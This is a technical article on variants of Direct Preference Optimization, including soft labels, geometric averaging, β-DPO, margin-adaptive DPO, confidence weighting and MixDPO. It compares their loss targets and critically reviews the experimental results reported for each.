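For any q above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so geometric averaging changes how fast the gap widens but gives it no finite target. The IPO version has a finite target, but it is 1/(2β) for every pair, and q only sets the pair's weight. Furuta and colleagues don't follow their own method exactly here, since literal substitution would make the target 1/(2β(2q − 1)). At β = 0.1, the target gap would then be 25 for the 60% pair and only 5.6 for the 95% pair.

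The table compares the losses on two pairs, each recorded once with the first response preferred. "Push" is the pair's weight in the gradient without the factor β, and a negative push narrows the gap. Conservative and robust DPO ignore q and use ε = 0.1:

| Loss | Push at βh = 0, q = 0.6 | Same, q = 0.95 | Push at βh = 3, q = 0.6 | Same, q = 0.95 | Target βh, q = 0.6 | Same, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
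| DPO, hard label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | None | None |
| Conservative DPO | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.17 | None | None |
| Soft label for each pair, as in margin matching | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 2.94 |
| Geometric averaging | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.06 | None | None |

Per-pair soft labels and geometric averaging start with identical pushes, so both discount the weak pair early in training. By βh = 3, the soft label pulls the weak pair's gap back hard, while geometric averaging keeps widening it. From about βh = 2.7, geometric averaging also pushes harder on the weak pair than on the strong one. A weak pair can easily reach a gap this large even if its own label contributes little, because training on other pairs moves the same parameters.

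### Why soft labels can lose to hard ones

To test their method, Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on labels from the larger PaLM 2-L. They took q from the probabilities that the larger model gave to the two possible verdicts, averaged over both presentation orders. On the usual datasets nearly all these labels lay between 0.95 and 1, so the researchers built new pairs with closer responses. PaLM 2-L also judged the results. These are win rates against its own responses:

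| Data | DPO, hard labels | DPO, soft labels | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic, helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic, harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, only q below 0.8 | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Ordinary soft labels did much worse than hard ones on the everyday plans, even though they predicted preferences best on average across three sets of test pairs. Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. They illustrate it with a toy problem of 100 possible actions, where the training data peak where reward is low. Soft labels recovered the preferences accurately, but the policy's most likely action stayed near that peak. The other two methods exaggerated the preferences enough to move the most likely action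 away from the peak.

This could also be described as the regularisation working. If every label is below 0.8, no target for βh exceeds 1.39, and the policy stays near its reference. The researchers generated text at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely next token, so a shift in probability affects the output only if it changes which token is most likely. A smaller β would raise every soft-label target for h and might have removed much of the difference. Geometric averaging did use a β that suited it, with its best results on the plans at 0.3, compared with 0.1 for DPO.

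These results are therefore compatible with Kim and colleagues'. In margin matching, the researchers can sharpen the labels by raising γ, using validation accuracy to choose how far, whereas the sharpness of a judge's raw probabilities depends on the judge.

### Changing β with the gap

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) adjust β during training and leave the labels unchanged. They first trained Pythia-1.4B on two versions of Anthropic's dialogue data. With the original pairs, which they call "low gap", raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 42% to 33%. A higher β helped in the "high gap" version, where they replaced each rejected response with one written by a fine-tuned Pythia model.

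They concluded that close pairs need a low β and clearly different pairs need a high one. Another explanation is that the rejected responses in the clearly different pairs resembled the policy's own writing, so training with a low β lowered the probability of text the policy needed to produce.

Their rule for a batch of pairs is

β = β₀(1 + α(M − M₀))

where M is the batch's average implicit reward gap, β₀h, M₀ is a running average of M, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. At β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch whose average gap is 0.5 above the running average gets β = 0.13. If it falls more than 1.67 below, β turns negative and training pushes the wrong way, a flaw that *Margin Adaptive DPO* points out. The method also keeps only 80% of each batch, favouring pairs whose gaps are near the average.

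M measures how far the policy has already separated the two responses, not how strongly people prefer one over the other. M starts at zero for every pair, so a strong preference that the policy hasn't learned yet looks like a weak one.

Pythia-2.8B trained with DPO won 51.5% of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses. Varying β alone raised this to 55.2%, filtering alone to 53.4%, and both together to 57.1%. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama 3 8B rose from 40.4% to 43.4%. Setting β separately for each pair worked badly. When 40% of the data came from the high-gap version, the win rate was 29.2% with DPO, 34.9% with a β for each batch, and 16.8% with a β for each pair. Wu and colleagues found that per-pair adjustment spread the gaps further apart, which suggests that outliers were self-reinforcing.

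### Amplifying the close pairs

*Margin Adaptive DPO* avoids this feedback by taking the gaps from a separate reward model, trained beforehand and then frozen. Let g be its reward gap in favour of the labelled winner. The loss for each record is DPO's multiplied by

w = σ(cg)/σ(g)

where c is above 1 for close pairs and falls below 1 once the gap exceeds a threshold τ. If both possible labels appear as often as the reward model predicts, the target for a pair below the threshold becomes βh = cg instead of g.

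With the strongest amplification in the experiments (c up to 4, τ = 7), the target for a 60/40 pair rises from 0.41 to 1.61, equivalent to an 83/17 split. The 95/5 pair also counts as close, and its target rises from 2.94 to 11.1. These finite targets require opposing labels for the same pair. With a single label, w only multiplies the DPO loss by a positive factor, and there is no finite target.

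The amplification comes mostly from giving little weight to labels that contradict the reward model. On the 60/40 pair, a label that agrees with the reward model counts 1.39 times as much as in DPO, and one that disagrees counts 0.42 times as much. On the 95/5 pair, the figures are 1.05 and 0.0003.

It damps obvious pairs much less. By the paper's formula, the target drops by at most 0.69 above the threshold, so a pair with g = 8 would still have a target above 7.3.

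Hyung Gyu Rho tested margin-adaptive DPO on film reviews with a 270-million-parameter model. A sentiment classifier gave each review a reward between −3 and 3, and simulated Bradley–Terry choices supplied the labels. When both responses in every pair came from the same fine-tuned model, the average reward after training was 1.62 with DPO, 1.67 with β-DPO and 2.23 with margin-adaptive DPO. When every pair set a generated review against a real negative one, the averages were 1.48, 1.76 and 1.95, respectively. Rho ran DPO only at β = 0.1 but reported the best of five or six settings for each of the two adaptive methods.

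Rho also tested each half of the method alone and found that amplification accounted for most of the gain. That was almost inevitable at τ = 7. Rewards between −3 and 3 can't differ by more than 6, so damping could only apply where the reward model overestimated a gap.

### Weighting by a small model's confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, do the opposite and give close pairs less weight. They train a small language model on 30% of the human-labelled pairs and use it to label the other 70%. They then train a larger model on those labels, multiplying each pair's loss by 2q − 1, where q is the probability the small model assigns to its label.

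This multiplier gives the same starting pushes as soft labels, 0.10 at q = 0.6 and 0.45 at q = 0.95. Because it is outside the logarithm, the strong pair keeps 4.5 times the weight of the weak one whenever their gaps are equal. As in DPO, the gap has no finite target.

The measure of success was how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above that of the same model before preference training. For Qwen2.5-7B with a 0.5-billion-parameter labeller:

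| Data | DPO on all human labels | Confidence-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpful | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Helpful and harmless | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 63.4% | 64.4% |

The small model's success as a labeller is surprising, because it agreed with the human labels only 63% to 65% of the time on the dialogue data. It may average out inconsistent human choices, as any reward model does. Scoring by another reward model could also give it an advantage, since reward models tend to give high scores to the same kinds of response. Each figure comes from one run, and the two columns measure improvement over different baselines because Afzali and colleagues fine-tuned each starting model on the responses its own labeller had preferred.

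The weighting itself has better support. On the combined dialogue data, it scored 75.2%, while a weight of q, which gives a coin-flip pair half the influence of a certain one, scored 70.1%. Keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs scored 71.3%. Reducing the influence of doubtful pairs almost to zero therefore worked better than discarding every pair below a cut-off. An earlier method that used a small model's labels without weights scored 72.0%, but its labeller was trained differently and agreed with the human labels less often (53% against 63%), so that difference may not come from the weights.

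### Drawing β from a distribution

All these methods assign each pair or batch a definite weight or β. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, treat β as random. They borrow the mixed logit model from economics, which allows people to differ in how sharply they respond to the same difference in utility. The loss is

−log(average of σ(βh) over a distribution of β)

and training learns the distribution together with the policy. In the lognormal version, log β follows a normal distribution, and the program estimates the average from 16 random draws. In the gamma version a formula gives the average directly, though evaluating it takes a sum of 1,000 terms. Training took 2% longer than DPO with the lognormal version and about 10% longer with the gamma version. Both distributions start with a mean of about 0.12.

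The average of σ(βh) rises with the gap h for any distribution of positive β, so there is still no finite gap that minimises the loss on a hard label. The distribution does change the shape of the loss, however. The gamma distribution includes values of β near zero, at which even a large gap predicts an almost even split. With its starting settings, it predicts 1.6% dissent at h = 100, compared with 0.005% for DPO at β = 0.1, and its gradient towards a larger gap is about 60 times as large. At h = −100, where the policy strongly contradicts the label, its gradient is only about a sixth of DPO's. Mislabelled pairs therefore affect training less than they do under DPO, but the loss does less to limit further growth in gaps that are already large.

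Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three datasets and had GPT-4-Turbo compare each with its supervised fine-tuned version. PRISM contains judgements from over 1,500 people with varied backgrounds and includes prompts about values and controversies. Community Alignment also covers different cultures:

| Data and model | DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
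| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The headline gain of 11.2 points comes from the top row, where DPO scores 51.1% and the gamma setting scores 62.3%. The paper's appendix, which covers more settings, reports 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for the same gamma setting, a gain of only 5.3 points. DPO's score differs by 7.6 points between the two tables, and the paper doesn't explain why. In the appendix, a lognormal distribution that stayed fixed throughout training scores 63.5%, so learning the distribution may have contributed very little, and a change in the shape of the loss could account for most of the improvement.

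Imai and colleagues argue that the method falls back to a single β when people's preferences are alike, citing Anthropic's dialogues as their example. If so, the gamma version should roughly match DPO on those dialogues, but it lost 11 points with one model and 17 with the other.

For the subgroups in PRISM, they measured the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With Pythia-2.8B, both versions of the method raised this difference relative to DPO in the groups they examined by age, gender, education and employment, and for all three types of conversation. The averages over all comparisons and over groups also rose. They conclude that the method preserves the preferences of smaller groups without making results worse for the rest.

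But a policy that widens all its gaps will improve on this measure for every group whose choices it mostly gets right, and the gamma loss keeps widening gaps for longer. The share of each group's choices that the policy ranks correctly would be more informative. The model also can't represent a group that prefers the other response, because a positive β changes only how strongly people favour a response, not which one they favour. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model different sensitivities to one shared idea of quality.

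### Can one judgement reveal the spread of β?

Imai and colleagues interpret the learned variance of β in MixDPO as a measure of how much preference strength varies, and find it generally highest on Community Alignment and lowest on Anthropic's dialogues. Such a measure would be valuable even without better win rates. But the loss depends on a pair only through h, so two records with the same h get the same weight, even if one rater was certain and the other undecided.

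Suppose β is 0.05 for half of all judgements and 0.15 for the other half. At a gap of h = 20, the two values predict 73% and 95%, which average 84.2%. With β fixed at 0.1, a gap of 16.7 also predicts 84.2%. If β is drawn afresh for each judgement, no number of judgements of the same pair can distinguish the two explanations, because for any distribution of β and any gap, some other gap with a fixed β gives the same probability.

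Comparisons among three responses can help distinguish a varying β from a fixed one, because gaps must add up. If A leads B by 20 and B leads C by 20, then A leads C by 40, and the varying β predicts that 93.9% prefer A to C. A fixed β that matches the 84.2% preference for A over B and for B over C predicts 96.6%. Detecting this difference would take several hundred judgements of A against C alone, and other departures from the Bradley–Terry model, such as a constant rate of careless clicks, would produce much the same result. Repeated choices by one person would be better evidence, since a decisive person should be decisive across many pairs. PRISM has such data, but MixDPO's loss doesn't link judgements by the same rater.

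The variance of β also depends on the scale of the gaps. Doubling every value of β and halving every gap leaves the loss unchanged but quadruples the variance. A dataset on which the policy develops larger gaps, perhaps because its responses are longer or easier to tell apart, would tend to end with smaller values of β and a smaller variance. In the gamma runs, Anthropic's dialogues ended with both a lower mean and a lower variance, which is consistent with a difference in scale. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would correct for scale, but it still wouldn't separate variation in β from the size of the gaps.

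### Noise, or a sign that two responses are close?

Margin-adaptive DPO amplifies close pairs and confidence weighting nearly removes them, yet the papers on both methods report gains over DPO. In *β-DPO*, Wu and colleagues call close pairs high-quality and informative, and lower β for them. But they also found that dropping the 20% of pairs with the largest gradients helped, because pairs with the smallest gaps are prone to flipped labels.

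Part of the conflict is about terminology. Pairs with the most negative gaps have the largest gradients. In these pairs the policy contradicts the label, and those labels are quite likely to be wrong. A pair with a gap near zero may be a close call, or one the policy hasn't learned. In Afzali and colleagues' experiments, low confidence refers to a small model's uncertainty, which is weak evidence of whether people found the choice hard. Margin-adaptive DPO amplifies close pairs mostly by overriding labels that conflict with its reward model. Both results fit the idea that close pairs are useful once their labels have been cleaned.

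Furuta and colleagues also suggest that pairs with modest confidence can be more informative, because both responses are often good. Their models did better on the new, closer pairs than on the original data, though the new pairs also contained responses from a stronger model.

A label on a close pair is weak evidence of which response is better, but it is a good guide to how far apart they are. The information one label carries about the log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and 0.05 at p = 0.95, so a developer learns about five times as much about the size of the gap from a label on the closer pair. Soft labels can use this information because they hold the gap near a small target. Weighting loses it, because a pair with almost no weight does little to stop other pairs from widening its gap.

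Training on pairs of near-identical refusals made models less safe in Razin and colleagues' experiments. If 55% of raters prefer one refusal in such a pair, a soft label sets the target at βh = 0.20. Confidence weighting reduces the pair's influence to a tenth of its usual level but sets no target, and margin-adaptive DPO at its strongest setting raises the target to 0.80. The soft label seems safest here, but it limits only the gap between the two refusals, and both could still become less likely.
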